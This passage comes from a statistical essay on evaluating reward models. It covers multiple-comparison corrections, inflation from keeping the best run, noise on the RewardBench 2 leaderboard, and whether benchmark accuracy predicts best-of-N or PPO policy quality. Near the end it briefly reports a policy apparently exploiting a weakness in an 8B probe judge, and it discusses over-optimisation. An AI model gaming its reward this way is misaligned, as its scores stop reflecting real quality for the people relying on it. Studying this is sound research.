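The table ranks these choices by the size of a typical effect relative to the noise in a comparison of single runs. A ratio of 2 is roughly the threshold for significance, and 2.8 gives 80% power. The noise estimate for T5 comes from the measured variation between seeds. The estimates for the other rows combine the sampling error from test items with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 points in the runs' true accuracies. If training is less stable than that, as it may have been in the 40-model study, those rows'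 ratios are too high. The first row's ratio is also inflated because it uses the best model in each size group. A choice with a low ratio can still be worth making if several independent comparisons agree, as they do for size.

| Choice | Comparisons | Median effect, points | Effect relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative to Llama 3 in the same size group | 6 | +9.1 | 8 |
| Learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ instead of $2\times10^{-5}$ | 3 | +10.6 | 7 |
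| Post-trained model instead of the raw pretrained one | 10 | +7.6 | 6 |
| 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, RewardBench 2 | 3 | +3.3 | 2.4 |
| 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, human votes | 3 | +1.9 | 2.3 |
| About four times the parameters, T5 | 6 | +2.0 | 2.1 |
| Two epochs instead of one | 6 | +2.0 | 1.3 |
| Three epochs instead of two | 5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| DPO or RL stage of Tulu 3 instead of SFT | 10 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

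## Selection and reporting in ablation tables and leaderboards

Researchers choose which variants of a reward model to train, how many runs to give each one, and which scores to report. They don't randomise these choices, so published tables are observational evidence. The differences in them come partly from the reward models and partly from the researchers' choices.

### How many tests a table contains

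A paper that compares five loss functions contains ten pairwise comparisons. If it also gives scores for six domains, as RewardBench 2 does, it contains 60. At the 5% level, 60 tests produce three false positives on average if all five losses are equally good.

That average does not depend on whether the tests are independent, but the chance of at least one false positive does. For 60 independent tests, it would be 95%. The ten comparisons within a domain share five models, however, so one score that is low by chance can produce several false positives at once. With normally distributed errors of equal size, the chance of at least one is about 29% per domain and 87% across six domains.

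Researchers rarely run 60 tests on an ablation table. More often they look down the columns and comment on the gaps that stand out, which has the same effect without the p-values. A remark that a new loss "especially helps on Safety" describes a gap picked from 60 because it stood out.

The easiest remedy is to run fewer tests. A group that decides in advance to compare four new losses with Bradley–Terry, on the overall average only, has four tests to account for.

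### Three corrections on five p-values

Suppose a group compares each of five alternative losses with the Bradley–Terry loss and gets p-values of 0.1%, 1.2%, 2.1%, 3.5% and 40%. Four of them are below 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests each p-value must be at most 1%. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and raises the threshold at each step, from 5%/5 to 5%/4 to 5%/3 and so on, until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive across the tests at 5% or less, however the tests depend on each other. Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm's method, and sometimes others are too, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni.

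The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises in equal steps. For five tests at a 5% false discovery rate, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The procedure finds the largest p-value within its limit and declares that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

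| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% (pass) | 1% (pass) | 1% (pass) |
| 1.2% | 1% (fail) | 1.25% (pass) | 2% (pass) |
| 2.1% | 1% (fail) | 1.67% (fail) | 3% (pass) |
| 3.5% | 1% (fail) | stopped | 4% (pass) |
| 40% | 1% (fail) | stopped | 5% (fail) |

So the same data support one, two or four new losses. Controlling the false discovery rate makes sense for a first screening, when the group will test the survivors again. Holm's method is safer for a claim that nobody plans to recheck. (The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related, which is not certain when every model is compared with every other.)

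With Bonferroni-corrected significance thresholds, the number of items needed for 80% power grows much more slowly than the number of tests, by a factor of 1.5 for five tests, 1.7 for ten and 2.2 for 60. If two models disagree on 15% of pairs, detecting a one-point difference takes 11,800 pairs in a single test, 17,500 as one of five, 20,000 as one of ten and 26,000 as one of 60. On a fixed test set, the minimum detectable effect grows instead. For Focus, the largest domain of RewardBench 2 with 495 items, it is 4.9 points in a single test and 7.3 points in one of 60.

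### Keeping the best of several runs

Suppose a group trains the same recipe several times and reports the best score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the recipe's mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54.

On RewardBench 2, one standard deviation is about 0.8 points. This assumes that runs of a recipe disagree on 10% of items and that their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier examples:

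$$\sigma_{\text{seed}} \approx \sqrt{0.005^2 + \frac{0.10}{2\times 1{,}290}} \approx 0.0080$$

Suppose the group has a new method that is exactly as good as the baseline. It trains the new method several times and keeps the best run, but trains the baseline only once. The last column gives the chance that the new method is significantly better in a paired test on the two checkpoints, which requires a lead of about 1.7 points.

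| Runs of the new method | Average lead, points | Chance of scoring higher | Chance of a "significant" lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 75% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 83% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 91% | 29% |

A worthless method with ten runs beats its baseline nine times out of ten. This takes no bad faith, because a group naturally spends its time on its own method and copies the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. (The 6% in the first row should be 2.5%. It is higher because a test on two checkpoints ignores part of the variation between training runs.)

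A hyperparameter sweep is somewhat different, because some settings really are better and the sweep is meant to find them. A run with a terrible learning rate has almost no chance of coming first, so if only four of twenty runs are competitive, chance inflates the best score about as much as it would with four runs. But even the real gain from tuning makes the comparison misleading if the baseline wasn't tuned.

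Of the 1.2-point lead for the best of ten runs, about 0.5 points come from the checkpoint itself and would show up again on new preference pairs. The other 0.7 come from luck with the test items. Someone who trains the recipe again gets a different checkpoint, so they should expect to lose all 1.2 points.

### Unequal numbers of runs in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues report their own reward models in 18 rows, each showing only the best run for one combination of base model and training data. They do not give the number of runs behind each row, but it must vary a lot, because most of the tuning runs used the SFT stage of Tulu 3 and they trained the 70-billion-parameter models only with settings that had already worked well.

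If the SFT row was the best of ten runs and the DPO row the best of three, selection raised the SFT score by about 0.55 points more than the DPO score. With the combined data, the DPO version still scored 0.5 points higher, so with equal numbers of runs the gap might have been about one point, which is too small for the benchmark to detect.

The same reasoning makes the effect of model size look larger. With the combined data, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 SFT leads the 8-billion-parameter version by 4.0 points. If the larger model's score came from one run and the smaller model's from the best of ten, the recipes' averages would differ by about 5.2 points. In both cases the unequal numbers of runs hide part of a difference, but they could just as easily have created one.

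Publishing every run would let readers make the adjustment themselves. A reader with ten scores for one recipe and three for another can take the best score in every possible set of three from the ten, average these, and compare the result with the best of the other recipe's three. Choosing the best run on validation data, as the study of 40 base models did, prevents luck on the test items from affecting the choice. The group that compared losses on HelpSteer2-Preference instead picked its learning rates and checkpoints by RewardBench score, so its RewardBench results contain some of that luck.

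### Eight models within 1.4 points

The models ranked eighth to fifteenth on the 2025 RewardBench 2 leaderboard have averages within 1.4 points of each other, which is less than half the benchmark's minimum detectable effect.

The scores of eight equally good models would typically span about 2.2 points, because each model would be lucky on different items. The actual span is smaller, partly because the eight are neighbours in a longer list. The average gap between adjacent ranks is 0.2 points, and resolving a gap that small would take about 294,000 equally weighted items.

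The group includes a 4-billion-parameter reward model, two with 70 billion parameters, and two Claude models acting as judges. On this evidence, someone choosing among them can reasonably go by cost, or by scores in a particular domain, where some differences are far too large to be due to chance. On Precise Instruction Following, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54.4 and QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 37.2. This 17-point gap remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 168 pairwise comparisons of eight models across six domains.

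The judges' scores also contain a small selection effect. Malik and colleagues prompted each judge in two ways, once to pick the best of four responses and once to rate each response separately, and reported the higher score. If the two prompts are equally good and give different results on 20% of items, keeping the higher score adds about half a point, which is more than the gap between most neighbours in the group.

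The standings have since changed, and the list has grown. A Stanford data collection has item-level results from 188 models on 1,824 items of the benchmark built by Malik and colleagues. These models form 17,578 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would give about 880 false positives if no two models differed. The item-level results do allow paired tests. A paired bootstrap is more suitable than McNemar's test because about 2% of the results are fractions, which occur when a judge gives several responses the same top rating.

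### Using the same test set for years

Developers score a model on a public benchmark, change something, and score it again. Over time, their changes may fit the benchmark's particular items as well as the task.

Luck alone is unlikely to put a model far ahead on a leaderboard. If developers scored a thousand equally good models on RewardBench 2, the highest score would be about 2.5 points above the average. A lead of ten points needs another explanation, such as better quality, training data that resemble the test items, or training data that include them.

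Malik and colleagues suspect that this happened with the first RewardBench. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlate less strongly for other groups' models than for their own, which they take as a sign of possible "metric capture". But the correlation could also be weaker because the best public models scored close together near the top of the first benchmark, and a narrower spread of scores tends to lower a correlation. Across 17 of Malik and colleagues' own reward models, the correlation is 0.97, but it falls to 0.90 without the three models they made bad on purpose (calculated from their published scores). The average drop of 20 points between the benchmarks is not evidence of overfitting either, since RewardBench 2 is harder by design.

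Land and Bikel's audit is better evidence, because it compared models on specific items. The top model on RewardBench 2 agreed with suspect labels about twice as often as other reward models did. That kind of advantage would probably disappear on a new test set.

Overfitting is easier to see in mathematical reasoning, where new competition problems appear every year. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested small language models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, most gains over the starting model were within the range of scores that the starting model got when only the evaluation's random seed changed. Many of the trained models did markedly worse on the 2025 problems. Part of such a drop could be regression to the mean rather than overfitting,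 since developers had published the models that happened to do well on the 2024 problems.

The best evidence against serious overfitting comes from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering benchmark with public validation data and hidden test data. Card and colleagues compared the score differences between 144 submitted systems on the two datasets and found a correlation of 0.99. Judging by the validation data, 19 systems had improved on the previous best by enough to give a comparison on the test data 80% power. Of these, 14 (74%) were significantly better on the test data, far more than would be expected if developers had badly overfitted the validation data. Card and colleagues had first excluded one system that scored over 20 points higher on the validation data than on the test data, because its developers had probably trained it on the validation data.

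Anyone can read RewardBench's pairs and labels, as with the public half of SQuAD. The SQuAD result suggests that repeated scoring alone does little harm, but that training on test items does a lot. However, that result is based on systems from 2018 to 2020, and reward model developers now use much larger collections of preference data, in which copies of test items are harder to find.

### Do similar models make small gaps easier to detect?

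A defender of old benchmarks could reply that the best models increasingly agree with each other, and a paired test detects a given gap more easily when the models disagree on fewer items. In the earlier example from Card and colleagues, 500 items were far too few to detect a 2-point gap when the models agreed on 90% of them, but enough when they agreed on 97.5%.

But in that example the gap stays at 2 points while disagreement falls to 2.5%. The better model then has to win 90% of the disagreements, which means correcting old errors while making almost no new ones. In most comparisons the wins are more evenly split. Let $f$ be the better model's share of the disagreements minus the other model's share, so that the gap is $\Delta = fd$. The number of items needed for 80% power is then

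$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{(fd)^2} = \frac{7.85}{f^2 d}$$

The number of items needed to detect a gap rises as the discordance rate $d$ falls, if the split of discordant items stays the same. With a 60–40 split ($f$ = 0.2), a discordance rate of 15% gives a gap of 3 points, which takes 1,300 items to detect. At 5% the gap is 1 point and takes 3,900 items, and at 2.5% it is half a point and takes 7,850. A lower discordance rate does make a gap of fixed size easier to detect, but gaps usually shrink as models become more alike, so the test set has to grow.

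### How much a small gain gets exaggerated

If a new loss truly improves accuracy by half a percentage point and the two models disagree on 15% of pairs, the better model alone is right on 7.75% of pairs and the worse model alone on 7.25%. We can simulate the published record by drawing many test sets with these probabilities, running McNemar's test on each, and keeping only the significant results. The table gives the long-run results, calculated with the normal approximation.

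| Test set | Power | Average significant gap, points | Exaggeration | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (equivalent to 1,290 items) | 7% | 2.6 | 5.1 times | 10% |
| 2,000 pairs | 9% | 2.1 | 4.2 times | 6% |
| 10,000 pairs | 25% | 1.0 | 2.0 times | under 1% |
| 50,000 pairs | 82% | 0.6 | 1.1 times | almost none |

If the true gain is half a point, a significant result on 2,000 pairs would on average show four times that gain. A follow-up study planned around the published 2.1 points would be much too small, because detecting 2.1 points takes about 2,700 pairs and detecting half a point takes 47,000.

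Many reward model papers include no significance test, so publication may not depend on significance. If groups publish whenever the new method scores higher, the average published gain on 2,000 pairs is 0.9 points, less than twice the true gain. But 28% of the comparisons go unpublished because the better method happened to score lower. Retraining noise would increase the exaggeration whether publication depends on significance or only on a higher score.

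### An audit from 2020

To estimate how often this problem arises in language processing, Card and colleagues collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests from the BERT era. Most of the papers reported neither significance tests on the test data nor item-level predictions, so Card and colleagues used regressions on the other published results to predict the expected size of each improvement and how often the models would agree.

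By these predictions, about 51% of the reported improvements would have been significant, and 46% had adequate power. Both estimates depend on the regressions, and the one for the size of improvements explained 69% of the variance.

The problem was worst on the smaller tests. SST-2, a sentiment test with 1,821 items, is almost the same size as RewardBench 2. Because the best models agreed on nearly everything, its estimated minimum detectable effect was only 1.0 point, but the average claimed gain was 0.6. For MRPC, with 1,725 items, the figures were 1.6 and 0.6. Card and colleagues suggested it might be time to retire both tests. QQP had 390,965 items, and its average claimed gain of 0.4 points was more than three times the minimum detectable effect.

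In 41 papers from a 2019 conference that used human ratings, the most common design had three raters and 100 items. With typical variation, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

### Reporting in four reward model papers

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how differently researchers now report uncertainty. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is. The first is RewardBench 2. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests a way of learning from the strength of preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model prefers a response, then uses the explanations to make reward models less biased.

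| Source | Training runs | Intervals | Paired test | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Some repeated, best one shown | None for the scores | None | None |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 30 seeds | Across seeds | A p-value, but the main text does not name the test | None |
| Ma and colleagues | Finished checkpoints | Across test pairs | None | None |
| He and colleagues, explainer | 3 seeds | Across test pairs, for each seed | Paired bootstrap | None |
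| He and colleagues, reward models | One score each | None | None | None |

The test of the explainer by He and colleagues is a good example. They trained it with three seeds and compared each version with two baselines on the same 300 response pairs, using a paired bootstrap. Five measures per comparison gave 30 p-values, all below 5%. The largest is 0.34% and the next largest is 0.08%. The Bonferroni threshold for 30 tests is 0.17%, so 29 results remain significant. All 30 remain significant under Holm's method, which compares the largest p-value with the full 5%.

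Their reward model results would have benefited from the same treatment. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, their method beat an equal amount of ordinary training data by 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points on three reward models. The published percentages imply 967 items. With a discordance rate of 15% and the same assumption about retraining as before, the p-values are about 3%, 8% and 77%, so none is significant after correction for three tests. Together the three gains are more convincing, averaging 2.0 points with a p-value of about 2% if they are independent.

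He and colleagues also conclude that general ability is largely preserved, based on JudgeBench scores that changed by +1.7, −1.3 and −0.4 points. With about 350 pairs, the 90% interval around each change is ±3.4 points, so the model that scored 1.3 points lower could have lost more than 4 points.

Ma and colleagues give a 95% Wilson interval of about 3 points on either side for each reward model in each of three domains. They write that these intervals confirm that the rankings are "statistically robust". But the intervals are for single models, and several of them overlap. Converting the published accuracies back into counts shows how close some of the models are:

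| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly, out of 2,830 | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 2,020 | 74 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 1,946 | 40 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 1,906 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 1,905 | 33 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1,872 | 318 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1,554 | |

If the discordance rate is about 22%, which is typical at this accuracy, a lead must be about 49 pairs to be significant. First and last place are therefore clear, but the order of neighbours in between is not, and a single pair decides third place. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling test pairs. That is appropriate for comparing finished checkpoints, but not for supporting the paper's further argument that the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. That argument depends on the ranking of only six models, and adding test pairs would not compensate for the small number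 of models.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained each variant with 30 seeds and a different split of the data each time, so their intervals on RewardBench 2 include variation from retraining and from the choice of training data. The intervals don't include variation from the choice of test items, because every model was tested on the same ones.

They also published a non-significant result, which is rare and useful. Using annotators' stated preference strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points (p = 0.41). If the test compared two independent groups of 30 runs, the standard error was about 0.7 points and the standard deviation of single runs was about 2.8. That is several times the spread of the T5 reward models, probably because each run also had different training data. Even with 60 runs, the 95% interval is −0.8 to +2.0 points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain.

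The evidence is stronger for their main result, the 3.0-point gain from using agreement between annotators as the measure of strength. If that comparison has a similar standard error and the two methods have lasting disagreements on 5% of items, the combined standard error is about 1 point. The p-value is then about 0.2%, or 0.7% after a Bonferroni correction for the four variants they compared with Bradley–Terry.

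## Whether accuracy differences appear in the trained policy

Two reward models can differ in pairwise accuracy and still produce equally good language models. Whether the difference matters depends on which responses the reward models select, or on how a policy changes when it trains on their rewards. Several groups have tested this by putting many reward models to use and comparing the results with the models' benchmark scores.

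### Picking the best of sixteen responses

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler test because it doesn't require training a policy. Malik and colleagues used the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven evaluations, which covered mathematics, code, factual recall, instruction following, reasoning and chat. For each of 113 reward models, they then selected the response to each prompt that the model scored highest. The average quality of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

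The standard interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models comes from a transformation that makes its error roughly normal:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r), \qquad \text{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

The confidence interval for the correlation is 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 reward models are treated as independent, but they aren't. Many of them presumably come from the 120 that Malik and colleagues trained, which share a handful of base models and two preference datasets. Two reward models that differ only in learning rate share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the second adds little evidence about whether the benchmark works for other families. If the 113 provide as much evidence as 20 unrelated models, the interval widens to 0.70 to 0.95, but the correlation is still clearly positive.

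The 113 models had a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation. This is the more serious limitation for anyone comparing similar recipes. Malik and colleagues published full results for 17 reward models. The correlation between benchmark and best-of-16 scores, calculated from these results, is 0.92 across all 17 models but 0.66 without the three that the group made deliberately bad by training them on flipped labels.

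If the slope and the noise stay the same but the spread of benchmark scores falls to a fraction $u$ of what it was, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If the 113 scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation would be only about 0.17 among reward models whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% power would take about 260 independent reward models. The correlation of 0.87 is therefore a good reason to prefer a reward model that scores 75 to one that scores 60, but very little reason to prefer one that scores 68.7 to one that scores 68.2.

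The strength of the policy matters too. When Malik and colleagues generated the 16 responses with better language models, too many were correct for the choice between them to make much difference. They used the weaker Tulu model because it separated the reward models better. That is sensible for validating a benchmark, but someone with a stronger policy should expect a smaller benefit from a better reward model.

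An earlier study had less encouraging results. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, ranked reward models by their best-of-5 results on outside benchmarks and found that the original RewardBench predicted the ranking poorly, while their own benchmark correlated positively with it. Their leaderboard includes only about eight reward models of the usual kind, which output a single number, and most of these are popular and fairly strong, so even a decent benchmark would probably correlate only weakly with the ranking.

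### Seventeen policies trained with PPO

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that updates the policy in small steps towards responses with higher rewards. They added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT against each of the 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine evaluations. The starting policy scored 54.1.

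| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

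Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark and policy scores is 0.72. It falls to 0.21 when one reward model is excluded, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark and badly degraded the policy trained with it.

The nine reward models in the first row are the most relevant for choosing between ordinary recipes. Their benchmark scores differ by up to 18.9 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them differ by at most 1.2. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.26, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.49. With nine models, the comparison has 80% power only for correlations above about 0.8, so this result doesn't establish that the true correlation is zero or negative. The policies' scores also correlate weakly with the first RewardBench (−0.10) and PPE's human votes (0.12), so the weak correlation isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

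The differences between the nine policies may be entirely noise. Two reward models with the same listed recipe, both based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, produced policies that scored 54.5 and 55.8, a gap of 1.3 points, which is larger than the range of the nine. Another pair with matching recipes produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. Together the two pairs imply a standard deviation of 0.76 points between repeats, compared with 0.39 among the nine policies. Two pairs give a very rough estimate, however.

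The wide interval shows that the experiment is too small to estimate the correlation precisely, but the slope is more informative here because a correlation mixes the size of an effect with the amount of noise. Each extra benchmark point went with a change of −0.02 policy points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Ten extra benchmark points would therefore add at most 0.4 policy points, or 0.7 if the noise is as large as the repeated pairs suggest. PPO with any of these nine reward models added about 6 points, so the experiment is large enough to rule out a substantial benefit from accuracy in this setting.

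Best-of-16 sampling with the same nine reward models gives a slope of 0.21 points per benchmark point, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.39. The benchmark scores therefore seem to measure something that affects selection, even if PPO was insensitive to it. I would be cautious about this conclusion because the result depends a lot on the reward model that scored 49.8.

The PPO experiment may have hidden some differences because Malik and colleagues report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint over a variety of hyperparameters. If a weak reward model improves the policy at first and harms it later, this procedure selects a checkpoint from before the harm. A group that trains for a fixed number of steps could see larger differences.

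### The effect of lineage

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score (72.9) also had the top best-of-16 result. But the policy trained with it scored 54.5, barely above the starting point and the lowest of the 14 policies whose reward models had normal labels. Across those 14, the correlation between benchmark and policy scores is −0.72.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to the models' different lineages, since the policy came from Tulu and the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They conclude that a reward model for PPO should start from a model in the same line as the policy. Performance also fell, though by less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO, as with the Skywork data. A weaker drift penalty didn't remove the gap.

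Policies trained with the three Llama-based reward models averaged 4.5 points less than those trained with the nine in the first row, a gap well beyond the noise. The cause is less certain. Every run used the same starting policy, so the experiment can't distinguish a lineage mismatch from some other property that makes Llama-based reward models bad for PPO. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, so their lineages differ only in the later training. Training a Llama Instruct policy against both kinds of reward model would settle this, because the Tulu-based reward models should then do worse if the mismatch is the cause.

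### Nine policies judged by voters

PPE came with a test on real users. In September 2024, Frick and colleagues took nine popular reward models and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the response with the highest reward as the chosen one and a response from a random rank as the rejected one. They trained one policy on each reward model's pairs with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes over six days.

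The resulting Arena scores range from 1172 to 1216. With that gap, the highest-scoring policy would win about 56% of votes against the lowest. The starting model scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored lower, though not significantly. Two of these four were Skywork models that score above 92 on RewardBench.

Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena scores. With nine reward models, a correlation needs a magnitude of at least 0.67 to be significant, and a correlation of −0.5 would have a confidence interval from −0.87 to 0.25. They also deliberately chose models with high RewardBench scores, which narrows the range of scores. The finding is a good reason not to choose between top models by RewardBench score, but it doesn't show that higher scores lead to worse policies.

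The same caution applies to the benchmark they propose instead. Its correlation of 0.77 with Arena scores has an interval from 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and domain. If these amounted to 20 independent measures with no predictive value, the highest correlation would average about 0.64 by chance. Average accuracy on the five correctness benchmarks correlates at 0.60 with Arena scores, but at only 0.33 without the top reward model, Athene-RM-70B.

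Voting noise accounts for only about 8% of the variance between the nine Arena scores, so more votes would barely have helped. The experiment needed more reward models, and a second policy trained from each one to measure how much DPO results vary between runs. Frick and colleagues say that cost limited them to nine reward models, and that the results may not carry over to other base models or to PPO.

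### How much accuracy ought to matter

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, could measure the true reward exactly because they used an artificial one. They trained ten reward models on Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the "golden" reward, standing in for human preferences, while the other nine served as imperfect copies. They compared how much golden reward a policy gained when trained on a copy and when trained on the golden model itself.

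Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Both figures come from 90 pairings that reuse the same ten reward models. If the pairings are treated as independent, the confidence interval for the PPO correlation is 0.46 to 0.73. With only ten independent cases, it would be −0.03 to 0.90, which is probably more realistic.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict in the simplest case, where the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. They solved their equations numerically, but for best-of-N sampling there is a short formula. If $a$ is the accuracy on random pairs of the policy's own responses, the share of the possible gain that the reward model captures is

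$$\sin\left(\pi\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

The share of a perfect reward model's improvement that is achieved is 70.7% at 75% accuracy and 72.9% at 76%. At 90% accuracy it is 95.1%, and at 91% it is 96.0%. So a one-point gain in accuracy should help, but only by about 1% to 2% of what a perfect reward model would add.

Their actual reward models did not follow this curve closely, and some with similar accuracy led to quite different amounts of over-optimisation, in which the policy's learned reward keeps rising after its true reward has stopped. This fits the T5 experiments, where reward models of similar accuracy but different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Two reward models can make equally many mistakes but differ in how many of them fall on the responses that an optimiser seeks out.

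Wen and colleagues found that taking a test set's responses from the policy itself did not consistently make the test set more predictive. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most predictive pairs matched a high-ranking response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards high-quality responses. Increasing the responses per prompt from two to five raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, a small gain given the scatter between repeated test sets.

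### Reward variance

Pairwise accuracy ignores how much a reward model's scores for two responses differ, but the size of that difference affects how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the starting policy writes, training raises the true reward only slowly.

A less accurate reward model can give the policy a stronger training signal. Suppose reward model A scores four responses, ordered from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, which ranks all six pairs correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 2, 1 and 3, which gets one pair wrong. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO weight each response by how far its reward is from the policy's average reward. For the best response, that distance is 0.015 under A and 1.5 under B, so B gives it a hundred times more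 weight.

Razin and colleagues conclude that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. They also conclude that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained, because the same reward model can give widely varying rewards to one policy's responses and similar rewards to another's. This dependence might help to explain the lineage result, but nobody has shown that the Llama-based reward models had low reward variance on Tulu's responses.

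However, multiplying A's rewards by 100 would make its training signal as strong as B's without changing its accuracy, and many training systems already rescale rewards. A single multiplier can't help, though, if the reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others.

### A small judge and a larger one

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) seems to show the problem in practice. The study used judges that check a response against a list of criteria. Most were "probes", which combine a frozen Qwen3 model with a small linear classifier that predicts whether the response meets a criterion. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy against each judge on science questions, and GPT-4o scored the resulting policies on 100 reserved prompts. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

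| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels (macro-F1) | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B judge that writes its verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The 8B probe was the most accurate judge and produced the worst policy. Its policy scored 0.137 lower than the 1.7B probe's, a difference with a p-value of about 0.6% if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. Because this is the largest of the ten pairwise gaps between five judges, a Bonferroni correction is appropriate, and it raises the p-value to about 6%. A paired test on the 100 shared prompts would probably give a lower p-value.

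With only 100 prompts, however, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.14 without pairing, or 0.10 if the policies' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps about as large as the biggest one it found. The paper's main comparison, between the 1.7B probe and the 8B judge that writes its verdicts, has a gap of 0.049 and a p-value of about 0.32.

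Each policy also came from a single seed. In Verma's reinforcement learning experiments, scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation here, the p-value for the comparison between the two probes would be about 11%. The accuracies are also uncertain, because they come from probes fitted on 2,400 responses, while training used a reward probe fitted separately on 500.

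Xie, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's rewards had saturated. In eight groups of four responses saved at step 800, the probe gave every response more than 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. This resembles the low variance in the theory, but the theory concerns the policy at the start of training. By step 800, the checkpoint they evaluated, the policy may have learned what the probe rewards. One response from the 8B probe's policy contained repeated fragments of chat formatting and scored zero with GPT-4o, which suggests that the policy had found a weakness in the probe. Measuring the variance at step 0 would show whether it was already low before training.

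### Too small to matter, or too small to see

Small accuracy gaps may not affect policies, or the experiments may be too small to detect an effect. The answer seems to differ between the two uses of a reward model.

For best-of-N sampling, the evidence suggests that reward model accuracy has a small effect. The slope is positive, and theory predicts that each point of accuracy adds one or two hundredths of the possible improvement, but no study has compared enough similar reward models to detect an effect that small. For PPO with a reward model from the same lineage, results from the nine Tulu policies suggest that small accuracy gaps hardly matter. Even at the top of the wider interval, a one-point gain on RewardBench 2 would add less than a tenth of a point to the policy's score.

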